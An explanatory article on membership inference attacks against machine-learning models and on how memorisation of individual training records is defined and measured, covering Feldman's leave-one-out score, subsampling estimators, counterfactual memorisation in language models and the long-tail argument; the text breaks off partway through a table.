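# Why some training records are far more exposed to membership attacks: memorisation and the long tail

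## Membership attacks and why averages hide the risk

In a membership attack, or membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given record was in the model's training data. The attacker already has the record, for instance a patient's chest X-ray.

Membership attacks began in genetics. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that anyone with a person's genetic data could use a medical study's published averages to work out whether that person was in the study, as Gaucher, Linder and colleagues recount in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026). Shokri, Stronati and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). Later work has found that such attacks often do little better than guessing on most records but succeed almost every time on a few. Most accounts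 attribute this unevenness to memorisation, meaning that a model's output on some records depends heavily on whether those records were in its training data, and to the "long tail" of rare cases that large datasets tend to contain.

### Records, models and loss

A record is one training example, such as a labelled image, a row of a table, or a document. The label is the answer the model should learn to give, like "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. A classifier takes in the record without its label and outputs a probability for each possible label. For example, it might output a 78% chance of pneumonia for a new X-ray (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026, *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*). The model predicts the label with the highest probability.

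Loss puts a number on how wrong the output is. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label, the usual loss for a classifier is

loss = −log *p*

with the natural logarithm. If the patient does have pneumonia, an output of 78% means a loss of about 0.25. An output of 99% would bring the loss down to 0.01, and an output of 5% would push it up to 3. Training is a long series of small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, its weights, which lower the loss on the training records.

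A language model works in much the same way, but predicts text instead of labels. At each point in a document, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss on the document is normally the average of −log *p* over the document's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token.

Accuracy is the share of records on which the model's prediction is correct. Training accuracy is the model's accuracy on its training records, and test accuracy is its accuracy on records from the same population that its builders kept out of training. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained a classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks. Its test accuracy was 92% and the gap between training and test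 accuracy was eight points, so it labelled practically every training picture correctly. A model with a large gap is overfitted. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, set the threshold at ten points, which they regard as lenient.

Membership attacks exploit differences in how a model performs on records inside and outside its training data. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one clinical language model had an average loss of 1.962 on training records and 2.216 on others.

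### The membership game

Researchers study these attacks as a game between a challenger and an attacker. In the version that Carlini and colleagues use, it goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a training dataset at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a random record from the training dataset (a member). On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population that is not in the training dataset (a non-member).
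3. The attacker receives this record with its correct label. The attacker may also query the model and draw further records from the population.
4. The attacker says "member" or "non-member", and wins if that is right.

Blind guessing is right half the time. To do better, attackers usually compute a score for the record and guess "member" if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the loss, since a low loss suggests a member. In stronger attacks, such as the likelihood-ratio attack, the attacker also trains reference models (or "shadow models") on data known to include or exclude the record, and compares the target model's output with theirs. Knolle and colleagues point out that such an attacker can pose as an ordinary user and may need to query the target model only once.

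### What membership gives away

An attacker who already has a person's record can still learn something sensitive by finding out that it was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients from its HIV registry, and an insurer holds an applicant's routine blood results, which do not mention HIV. If the insurer can establish that those results were in the training data, it learns that the applicant has HIV. Homer's genetic study allowed the same kind of inference, because the published averages described people with a particular condition. Knolle and colleagues give a present-day example, a model trained on cancer patients that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work. They add that membership may be harmless when a model is trained on the general population.

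Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, accepts the registry case but thinks it is untypical. In his example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in some training data. She knows a few facts about him, such as his age, job and postcode, and finds that a record with those values was a member. Unless the data cover the whole population, that record could belong to somebody else with the same values, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data cover everyone, Alice can tell that Neil is in them without an attack. She might still want to learn his income, but if several matching records show very different incomes, she cannot tell which is his.

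How reassuring this is depends on what the attacker already has. Deniability is strong if Alice has only a postcode and an age, but weak if she has Neil's genome or X-ray, which hardly anyone else could share. She would first have to obtain one of these, though, and *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) stresses that an attack is far more worrying if it works with much less information about the person. When Knolle and colleagues tested this on emergency-department records, attacks were generally weaker if the attacker had only basics such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, but some patients remained highly exposed.

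*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) raises another objection, which concerns the game itself. Members and non-members come from the same population, so if that population consists of lung cancer patients, the attacker already knows that the target has lung cancer. The paper argues that finding out who was in the training half adds nothing. That is right about the benchmark, but an insurer who tries the attack on a registry does not know whether the applicant has the disease, and the people outside the registry are mostly healthy.

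Membership is also worth measuring for a technical reason, even where it reveals little. Gaucher and colleagues describe membership inference as the simplest meaningful privacy attack, so a model that leaks membership may have worse problems, including the release of whole training records.

### Counting the errors

An attacker can miss a member or wrongly label a non-member as a member, and a single accuracy figure combines both errors. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. When members and non-members are equally common, accuracy is (1 + advantage) / 2.

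Shokri and colleagues' attack on a model trained on Texas hospital discharges was more than 70% accurate. Jebreel and colleagues put its true-positive rate at 86% and calculate a false-positive rate of about 39%, which gives an advantage of 0.47. The share of the attacker's accusations that are correct also depends on how many of the candidates are members. If half are members, 69% of the accusations are correct. If only a tenth are, which is closer to real life, the share drops to about 20%.

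The general formula, where π is the share of candidates who are members, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

with TPR and FPR for the two rates. When π is small, the false-positive rate dominates the denominator. Even a likelihood-ratio attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a true-positive rate of 4.1% slips from 97.6% precision when half the candidates are members to 82% when a tenth are. At one in a hundred it would be 29%. This is why researchers now report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, typically 0.1% or less. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) finds the measure in keeping with European and British data-protection guidance as well.

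Many studies also report the area under the curve, or AUC. As the attacker loosens the threshold, the true-positive and false-positive rates both rise, and plotting the first against the second gives the curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The attack on the clinical language model above had an AUC of 0.539 and caught 1.46% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

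AUC averages over every threshold, including those too lax for any sensible attacker to use, so it can make an attack look better than it is. Carlini and colleagues tested an attack based on loss alone against their CIFAR-10 model, and it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Many pictures are so easy that a model gives them a tiny loss whether or not it trained on them. Among the 1% with the highest loss, the attack labelled every picture a non-member and was always right, so it could reliably identify some non-members but was useless for finding members.

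### Two attacks with the same average

Carlini and colleagues make the case against averages with an invented pair of attacks. A selective attacker is always right about a known 0.1% of people and tosses a coin for the rest. A uniform attacker is right with probability 50.05% about everybody. Among 100,000 people, half of them members, the expected numbers of correct guesses are:

| | Selective attacker | Uniform attacker |
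|---|---|---|
| Among the 100 known people | 100 | 50 |
| Among the other 99,900 | 49,950 | 50,000 |
| Total | 50,050 | 50,050 |

Both attackers have an accuracy of 50.05% and an advantage of 0.001. If the selective attacker accuses only people they know to be members, they name about 50 of the 100 people whose status they know, and are never wrong. The uniform attacker is equally unsure of every guess, so a list cut to 100 names would still contain about 50 members and 50 non-members. Being on that list reveals almost nothing about a person, whereas the selective attacker's accusations fully reveal the membership of the people named. AUC would not show this risk either, since the selective attacker's AUC is about 0.501.

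### One record at a time

Reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate reveals attacks that confidently identify only a few members, but it still pools everyone's records into one figure. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd "name and shame" system, which publishes only whether one particular person is in the training data. That person has no privacy, yet over a dataset of *N* records, no attack on the system can have a true-positive rate more than 1/*N* above its false-positive rate. With 50,000 records, that is 0.002 percentage points, and adding more records that the system doesn't expose makes it look even safer.

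Repeating the game with the same record measures the risk to that record. In each round, the coin decides whether the record goes into the training data, and the rest of the data vary, so the attacker's error rates apply to that record alone. The record's exposure is how well the best available attack does in this version of the game. Aerni and colleagues measured exposure for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures using 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the pictures. Across the whole dataset, the likelihood-ratio attack caught 4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At the same false-positive rate, it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed picture.

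Knolle and colleagues found the same pattern in seven medical datasets, using 200 models for each. Attack results pooled across patients were close to guessing, but attacks on a few patients were nearly perfect. Ordinary overfitting does not explain this, because the researchers took steps to prevent it and their models diagnosed about as well as published ones.

These measurements are biased when researchers draw all their training sets from one fixed pool. The sets overlap and the models vary too little, so records look more exposed than they are. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this effect in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*. If each training set is half the pool and the choice of data is the only source of variation, a record with a true AUC of 0.75 would appear to have an AUC of 0.83. A record at 0.5 would stay at 0.5, so the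 bias exaggerates differences between records but does not create them. Jälkö and colleagues also show that a single threshold for the whole dataset gives different records different false-positive rates, which is another reason to distrust the pooled figure.

Jebreel and colleagues are sceptical of membership attacks in general. They reviewed 61 published pairings of an attack with a dataset and found only 16 in which at least 95% of accusations would be correct if a tenth of the candidates were members. No attack met all their conditions for a real threat, which also covered overfitting, the model's competitiveness and the computation the attack required. They also object that an attack may flag a record in one training run and miss it in the next. Their criticism is fair for the typical record, and no ordinary attacker could train 20,000 models to tune a threshold. But the most exposed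 CIFAR-10 picture was a member in roughly 10,000 of those training runs, and the attack missed it in only about one in a thousand of them.

The same algorithm processed that picture and the thousands of others that the attack could hardly tell from non-members. Why are some records in a dataset so much more exposed than others?

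## Measuring memorisation by leaving a record out

The greater exposure of some records is usually explained by the model having memorised them and not others. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) made this measurable with a formal definition of memorisation for the label of a single record, apparently the first. The measure is the difference in how often models get the label right when trained with the record and without it.

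### Feldman's definition

Take a training dataset *S* and a training algorithm *A*. Record *i* has an input *xᵢ*, such as a photograph, and a label *yᵢ*. The label memorisation of record *i* is

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*] − Pr[*h′*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*]

where *h* is a model that *A* produces from all of *S*, and *h′* is a model that *A* produces from *S* without record *i*. The probabilities are there because training involves chance. It starts from random weights and takes the records in random order, so two runs on the same data give two different models. In words, label memorisation is how much more often models label a record correctly when it was in their training data than when it was left out.

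Suppose 99% of models trained with an ordinary photograph of a bee label it correctly, and 97% of models trained without it do too, so the photograph's score is the difference, 0.02. For an odd photograph of a bee, seen from behind and half hidden by a petal, the figures might be 98% and 20%, which gives a score of 0.78. Scores can range from −1 to 1, but negative ones are rare because training on a record seldom makes a model worse at labelling it. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised if its score is above a fixed value such as 0.5.

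The same comparison also measures a training record's influence on another example, which is the change in the probability that a model labels that example correctly when the record is added to the training data. Memorisation is then a record's influence on itself, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) and many other papers describe it this way.

### Fitting and overfitting

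A model fits a training record if it gives the right label for it. Fitting is so common that it reveals little: Feldman notes that deep learning models typically fit 95% to 100% of their training records, even when their test accuracy is only 50% to 80%. Rearranging the definition shows how fitting and memorising are related:

error on the record when trained with it = error when trained without it − mem

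Models trained without the odd bee photograph misclassify it 80% of the time. The algorithm can only reduce that error to 2% by memorising the label, and the drop gives a memorisation score of 0.78. Models trained without the ordinary bee photograph misclassify it only 3% of the time, so there is hardly anything left to memorise. The algorithm fits both photographs, but only the odd one has to be in the training data for that.

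Overfitting is a property of a whole model, which section 1 measured by the gap between training and test accuracy. Feldman proved that this gap is the average of the memorisation scores:

expected average of mem over the training records = expected training accuracy − expected test accuracy

The proof takes a few lines. Draw a training dataset of *n* records at random. The first probability in the definition, averaged over the records, is the training accuracy. For the second, remove one record. The remaining *n* − 1 are a random training dataset, and the removed record is a fresh draw from the same population, so the probability of labelling it correctly is the test accuracy. Strictly, this is the test accuracy of models trained on *n* − 1 records instead of *n*, but the difference is negligible. (Feldman's paper prints the two error rates in the wrong order, which would make the average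 negative.)

Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier has a gap of eight points, so its 25,000 training pictures should have an average score of about 0.08. Every picture might score 0.08, in which case none would stand out, or 2,000 might score 1 and the other 23,000 might score 0. The gap is the same in both cases, so, like an attacker's average accuracy, it doesn't show which records are exposed.

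Some earlier research defined memorisation as the gap. In *SoK*, a survey of the competing definitions, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) reject this partly because an average cannot show which individual records are memorised. They add that memorisation usually begins before overfitting, in the sense of the stage of training at which performance on new data starts to get worse.

### Why direct measurement is too expensive

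Feldman's formula compares two probabilities, and the only way to estimate them is to train models repeatedly and count the correct answers. If the true probability is *q*, the share of correct answers among *k* models has a standard error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*k*), which is at most 1/(2√*k*). Reducing the standard error to 0.1 can take 25 models.

One batch of models trained on the full dataset is enough to estimate the first probability for every record. But estimating the second requires a separate batch for each record, trained without that record. With 50,000 records and 25 models per record, that is 1.25 million training runs. Halving the standard error to 0.05 would take four times as many runs, or five million.

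Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained models on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. Each model took about four hours to train on one graphics processor. At that rate, 1.25 million runs would take one processor about 570 years.

### The subsampling estimator

Their solution was to leave out many records at once. It works like this:

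1. Draw *t* random subsets of the training dataset, each containing *m* of the *n* records.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each record, divide the models into those whose subset contained it and those whose subset did not.
4. Subtract the share of correct answers in the second group from the share in the first.

Every model now contributes to the score of every record, since each record is either in that model's subset or left out of it. The number of training runs no longer grows with the number of records and depends only on how precise the scores need to be.

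The estimator slightly changes what the score means, because it averages over many smaller datasets instead of comparing the full dataset with the full dataset minus one record. Larger subsets are closer to Feldman's original definition, but they leave fewer models trained without any given record. Feldman and Zhang trained each model on 70% of the data, using 4,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Training the 4,000 CIFAR-100 models would take a single processor a little under two years.

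They also proved a bound on the error. If *p* is the smaller of *m*/*n* and 1 − *m*/*n*, then for each record

expected squared error ≤ 1/(*pt*) + 1/((1 − *p*)*t*) + e^(−*pt*/16)/2

The first two terms cover chance variation in the two shares, one for each group of models. The third covers the chance that the random draw puts very few models in one of the groups, and it vanishes when *t* is large. The error is measured from the true average over subsets, so the bound does not cover the gap between that average and Feldman's original score.

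In the odd bee example, 4,000 models are each trained on a 70% subset. About 2,800 models had the photograph in their subset, and 98% of them label it correctly. Of the roughly 1,200 trained without it, 20% label it correctly. The score is therefore 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. With *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 4,000, the bound on the squared error is 1/1,200 + 1/2,800, or about 0.0012, so the standard error is at most about 0.035. This bound allows for the worst case. The usual formula for the difference between two proportions gives a standard error of about 0.012 for these figures. Both values are small enough to distinguish this photograph clearly from one that scores 0.02.

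The estimates are reliable in practice. Feldman and Zhang calculated scores from two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 models and got nearly the same results. Scores from different types of neural network were also similar, particularly when the networks were about equally accurate. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) checked the estimator against the original definition by leaving out 150 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images one at a time, and found that its estimates closely tracked the true scores.

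Researchers have also tried quicker methods, with mixed success. The 2025 paper recorded the point in training after which a model always labels a record correctly, which takes far fewer runs than the estimator. The timing of this point had a correlation of 0.81 with the estimator's scores, so records that a model learns late tend to be the ones it memorises.

Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by training most of the network once, on all the images, and retraining only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with a score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method. The shared part of the network had already trained on every image, so no image was fully left out of any model.

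Influence functions use calculus to approximate, without retraining, how a model would change if a record were missing. Usynin and colleagues point out that the approximation rests on assumptions that deep networks violate, and that its results often correlate poorly with real leave-one-out scores. They recommend retraining when it is feasible.

### Counterfactual memorisation of text

A document has no label to get right or wrong. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore allowed any measure of performance, *M*, in place of correct labelling. The counterfactual memorisation of a document *x* is

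mem(*x*) = average of *M*(*f*, *x*) − average of *M*(*f′*, *x*)

where *f* is a model trained on a random subset of the data that contains *x*, and *f′* is a model trained on a random subset that does not. Random subsets are part of this definition, whereas for Feldman and Zhang they were a way of approximating another one.

Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy for *M*. At each point in the document, they gave the model the true text so far and checked whether its most probable next token was correct. A score of 0.3 means that models trained with the document were 30 percentage points more accurate on its tokens than models trained without it.

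*On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) instead uses the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a record, which is sensitive to changes that accuracy misses. If training on a document raises the probability of the correct token from 60% to 99%, accuracy stays the same because that token was already the top choice, but the loss on it falls from 0.51 to 0.01.

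Zhang and colleagues' experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models were tiny by current standards, with about 112 million weights each. They used three collections of English text: news articles (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and Wikipedia. From each collection, they took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 models, each on a random 25% of them. For any given document, about 100 models were trained with it and 300 without it.

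Training ran for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, far more than developers of large models usually make. After about five epochs, the models began to get worse on new text. By the end, the RealNews models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1% in new ones. If the gap lemma carries over to tokens, the average memorisation score was about 0.165.

Text that looked unlike ordinary English prose scored highest. A press announcement entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, and a recipe with a list of ingredients and a page that mixed English with Arabic both scored 0.58. Among websites, the United Nations Digital Library stood out for high scores, probably because it has so many multilingual documents, and so did a site that publishes television listings. News reports of particular events scored lower. For example, a report about a Texas school that suspended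 a student and then reversed its decision scored 0.28.

Pages built from a template scored close to zero. RealNews contained many notices about new stock options that differed only in the company, the date and the prices. Two of them scored about 0.036, because the models could learn nearly everything in them from the other notices.

Zhang and colleagues measured how easy a document was by adding the accuracy of models trained on it to the accuracy of models not trained on it. Memorisation scores were highest for documents of intermediate difficulty. Models could predict the easiest documents without training on them, and could not predict the hardest ones even after 60 epochs.

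Scores generally rose as training went on. About 59% of RealNews documents had a higher score at every successive check, and no document's score fell by a meaningful amount. Still, 85% of the documents never scored above 0.2.

The rankings stabilised with surprisingly few models. Rankings from 192 models had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with those from all 400. Feldman and Zhang needed thousands of models for images, probably because each model yields only one right or wrong result per image, but one for every token in a document.

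Even 192 training runs would be infeasible for a large language model, so researchers have devised substitutes. *TRAP* (2026) compares just two models, one trained on the text and a reference model trained on other text of the same kind. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) needs only one training run. It uses difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, to compare how much a model improves on documents it has just trained on with its improvement over the same period on documents it has not yet trained on.

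### Reciting text verbatim

In news stories and lawsuits about language models, memorisation usually means that a model reproduces a passage from its training data word for word. Researchers often test for this by prompting the model with the start of a passage and checking whether it continues with the exact original text. The test doesn't include a second model trained without the passage, so it cannot show what the model would have produced if the passage had been left out.

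Repetition affects the two kinds of memorisation in opposite ways. Repeated text is easier to extract from a model, which *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the most widely corroborated finding in this research. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on data with duplicates generated ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data.

Zhang and colleagues found the reverse for counterfactual memorisation. Among the roughly 38,000 of their RealNews documents that had at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). When many copies exist, models trained without one of them have usually trained on others, so leaving it out makes less difference.

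In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in one experiment. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers. In the full set, 1,000 of the question-answer pairs were unique. For another 100, they included the original answer and four variants, each with one token changed. They then asked the models the questions and scored how closely the replies matched the true answers, from 0 to 1.

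| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss from training on the record | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Match between reply and true answer | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Near-duplicates cut the with-and-without score to about a third of its value, but made the models' replies about five times closer to the original. Anyone who used that score to find text at risk of being reproduced would pick the wrong records.

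Duplicates explain only part of this disagreement. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on strings from an artificial language with known grammar rules. They followed three strings, one common, one less common and one rare. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the model memorised the common string first, after 6 epochs, and the other two after 10 and 12. When they instead compared the model with one trained without the string, the order was reversed.

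The comparison model was trained on no copies of the string, so hidden duplicates could not have helped it. But common strings share more of their grammar with the rest of the data, and the model could largely predict them from that. The other data helped less with the rare string, so training on that string made a difference sooner.

Ghosh and colleagues also propose a stricter test, called contextual memorisation. A model trained without a string first gets better at predicting it, then gets worse as it starts to memorise other strings. They count a string as memorised only if the model trained on it predicts it better than the model trained without it ever did. This suits their aim of separating memorising from learning the language. The ordinary comparison is more relevant to membership attacks, because an attacker can exploit any difference between the two models, including one that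 arises because the model trained without the string has got worse.

The two kinds of memorisation can also occur together. Zhang and colleagues stress that the right prompt may make a model recite a rare document with a high counterfactual score.

### Hard cases

Famous sentences are the clearest example of text that models can recite but that doesn't get a high memorisation score. The ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" appears on countless web pages. Models trained without one of those pages will complete the line just as well, so that page's score for it is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues designed their measure to filter out common knowledge in this way, and the low score is also right for judging the privacy of a single page. To find out whether a model has stored the sentence, though, researchers would have to leave out every page that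 quotes it.

Getting a model to produce the sentence does not show that the model memorised it either. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, examined a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen text, and treats success as evidence of memorisation. The method worked for Gretzky's line on Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, but it also worked for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, too late to be in the model's training data.

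Cooper and colleagues suggest comparing a model's training text with similar text it cannot have trained on. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of another model, OLMo 2 32B, and 5,000 from entries that appeared after its training data ended. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next ten exactly for 7.5% of the training passages. At the threshold set by the newer passages, the false-positive rate was 1.8%, about a quarter as high. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Long matches are therefore much stronger evidence of memorisation than short ones, which are weak evidence.

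Duplicate records cause a different difficulty. Suppose the odd bee appears twice in the dataset, and training on either copy is enough to teach a model its label. Under Feldman's original definition, both copies score 0, because removing one leaves the other. The subsampling estimator instead gives each copy a score of about 0.23. With 70% subsets, about 30% of the models that lack the first copy also lack the second, so models without the first copy are right 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 20% = 74.6% of the time, compared with 98% for models trained on it. In general, if each subset contains a share *r* of the data and there are *k* copies, the score is 0.78 × (1 − *r*)^(*k* − 1).

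| Copies in the dataset | Original definition | 70% subsets | 25% subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The last column shows why scores in the 2021 text study, which used 25% subsets, would fall gradually as copies accumulated instead of dropping straight to zero. Real models do not follow the formula exactly. For Meeus and colleagues' experiment, which used five versions of each answer and 50% subsets, the formula predicts a sixteenfold fall in the score. The actual fall was about threefold, evidently because the models learned less from one version than from five.

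Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, see the duplicate problem as a sign that Feldman's score measures the wrong thing. They argue that a model may have memorised both copies, and that the score only measures how well it can predict a record from the rest of the data. Their alternative gives every training image a second, random label. They add a small output to the network that learns to predict these labels from the network's internal representation of each image, without affecting the rest of training. Because the random labels follow no pattern, the output can only succeed if that representation contains details specific to the image. On CIFAR-100, the output's accuracy on individual images had almost no correlation with Feldman's score (0.08).

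Becker and colleagues are right that a low score does not prove that a model has stored nothing about a record. A network can retain details of an image even if training on that image has no visible effect on the network's predictions. But a membership attacker needs such an effect, and Feldman's comparison tests for one directly. The more serious problem with duplicates is deciding what to leave out. If a patient has two nearly identical X-rays in a dataset, removing one measures the exposure of that X-ray, but measuring the patient's exposure requires removing both.

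A mislabelled image usually gets a high score. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* gives the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". Practically no model trained without this photograph would call the cat a chair. If 95% of models trained with it do, its score is 0.95, higher than the odd bee's. The score measures agreement with the dataset's label, whether or not that label is correct, so it cannot distinguish useful from harmful memorisation.

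A record's memorisation score also depends on the training algorithm. Feldman points out that when a mislabelled record has many correctly labelled neighbours, an algorithm can infer the right label from them and need not memorise the wrong one. An algorithm that resists fitting isolated records, or that uses differential privacy to limit the effect of any single record, might still classify the photograph as a cat, in which case its score would be close to 0.

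The last case is a text too garbled to learn. If models predict 10% of its tokens without training on it and 12% after training, its score is only 0.02. This score is low because the models failed to memorise the text, but a template page can have the same score because models predict it well whether or not they trained on it. Many of the hardest documents in the 2021 study were badly formatted or contained foreign languages, but multilingual pages were also among those with the highest scores. The difference was whether the models had learned the text. A larger model or more epochs could move the same garbled page from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

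## Feldman's argument that accurate learning requires memorisation

The most accurate deep learning models tend to fit nearly all their training labels, although statistics textbooks usually treat memorisation as a fault. In the textbook view, a model that fits every odd or mislabelled record should do worse on new data, so training methods often penalise complexity, which is called regularisation. The methods that produce the most accurate models can fit over 90% of the labels in ImageNet even after researchers replace them all with random ones. Some theorists had shown that fitting the training data this closely can be harmless, but in the problems they studied, methods that left some records unfitted were just as accurate.

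Feldman proved that if the data have a long tail, no training algorithm can get close to the best possible accuracy without memorising labels, including many that will never be useful.

### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, and their frequencies have a long tail. Photographs of birds, for instance, cover many species, angles and backgrounds, most of them rare.
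2. A learner cannot reliably predict the label of a subpopulation from which it has seen no example.
3. Learning the label of one example improves the learner's predictions on the rest of that subpopulation.
4. A single example does not reveal how common its subpopulation is.

A training dataset of *n* records from such a mixture will contain many singletons, records that are the only ones from their subpopulation. Some are atypical records, from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/*n*. Each of these subpopulations will supply about one in every *n* future records, so memorising its one label improves accuracy by about 1/*n*. Other singletons are outliers, from subpopulations so rare that the model will probably never be given another member. The learner cannot distinguish the two kinds, so it can benefit from memorising the atypical records only if it memorises the outliers too.

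As evidence of the long tail, Feldman cites image collections with detailed human annotations. In one of them, a few kinds of object account for most of the examples, and the ways a bus or a person can be partly hidden follow a similar pattern. Subpopulations need not match any category people have named, because similarity depends on how the model represents the data.

### The theorem

The simplest version of the theory has *N* possible inputs, each of which stands for a whole subpopulation. Every input gets a frequency drawn at random from a fixed list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. A separate random draw sets the true labels. The learner receives *n* labelled records, and its error is the probability that its model mislabels a fresh one, averaged over all these draws. The main result is then

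expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of mislabelled singletons

The lowest achievable error is the lowest error any learner could reach with the same data. It can be well above zero, since nobody can know the labels of subpopulations missing from the dataset. The full theorem has similar terms for inputs that appear twice, three times and so on.

The cost per mislabelled singleton, τ₁, is the expected frequency of an input that has appeared exactly once. An input with frequency α appears exactly once among *n* records with probability *n*α(1 − α)^(*n* − 1). Averaging α with these probabilities as weights gives

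τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n* − 1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n* − 1)]

where E is the average over the frequencies an input might have.

The proof considers one training dataset at a time. The expected error is a sum over all inputs. Each input contributes its expected frequency given the data, multiplied by the probability that the model mislabels it. Frequencies and labels are drawn separately, so the labels contain no information about the frequencies, and every input that appears once in the dataset (a singleton) has the same expected frequency, τ₁. The best learner labels every input in the dataset correctly, because it has seen their labels, and gives each unseen input its most likely label, which no other learner can improve on. A learner that mislabels a singleton therefore adds τ₁ to its expected error and cannot offset this on other inputs.

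Strictly, this shows only that a learner must fit singletons. To conclude that it must also memorise them, we need the relation between fitting and memorising from section 2. Suppose there are ten equally likely labels and the rest of the data give no clue to a singleton's label. Models trained without the singleton will mislabel it 90% of the time, so a learner that fits it must memorise it, with a memorisation score of 0.9.

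### How much accuracy is at stake

Feldman's main numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training records, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the records are singletons. The subpopulations of these roughly 8,500 singletons will together supply about 8% of future records.

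In a problem with ten equally common classes, a guess is right a tenth of the time, so a learner that guesses on these subpopulations loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The best possible learner already has an error of about 15%, because another 17% of future records come from subpopulations missing from the training data, and it can only guess at those.

A second example has just two frequencies, which makes the trade-off easier to see. Take 1,000 training records, 500 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/1,000 each, and 500,000 with a frequency of 1/1,000,000 each. Each group makes up half the data. The expected numbers of singletons are

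500 × 1,000 × (1/1,000) × (1 − 1/1,000)^999 ≈ 184 atypical records

500,000 × 1,000 × (1/1,000,000) × (1 − 1/1,000,000)^999 ≈ 500 outliers

So memorising 73% of the singletons has almost no benefit. Memorising each of the other 27% reduces error by 1/1,000, so the average benefit per singleton is about 0.27/1,000, or 0.27/*n*. A learner that mislabels all 684 adds 18.5 percentage points to its error. Nearly all of that comes from the 184 atypical records, since the subpopulations of all 500 outliers together supply only 0.05% of future data. A learner given the true frequencies could skip the outliers with almost no increase in error. Without those frequencies, it should memorise everything, because memorising an outlier does no harm in this model.

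Which records are worth memorising depends on the size of the dataset. These are the expected figures for the same population with more training records:

| Training records (*n*) | Singletons from subpopulations of frequency 1/1,000 | Singletons from subpopulations of frequency 1/1,000,000 | τ₁ | Extra error if all singletons are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 184 | 500 | 0.27/*n* | 18.5 points |
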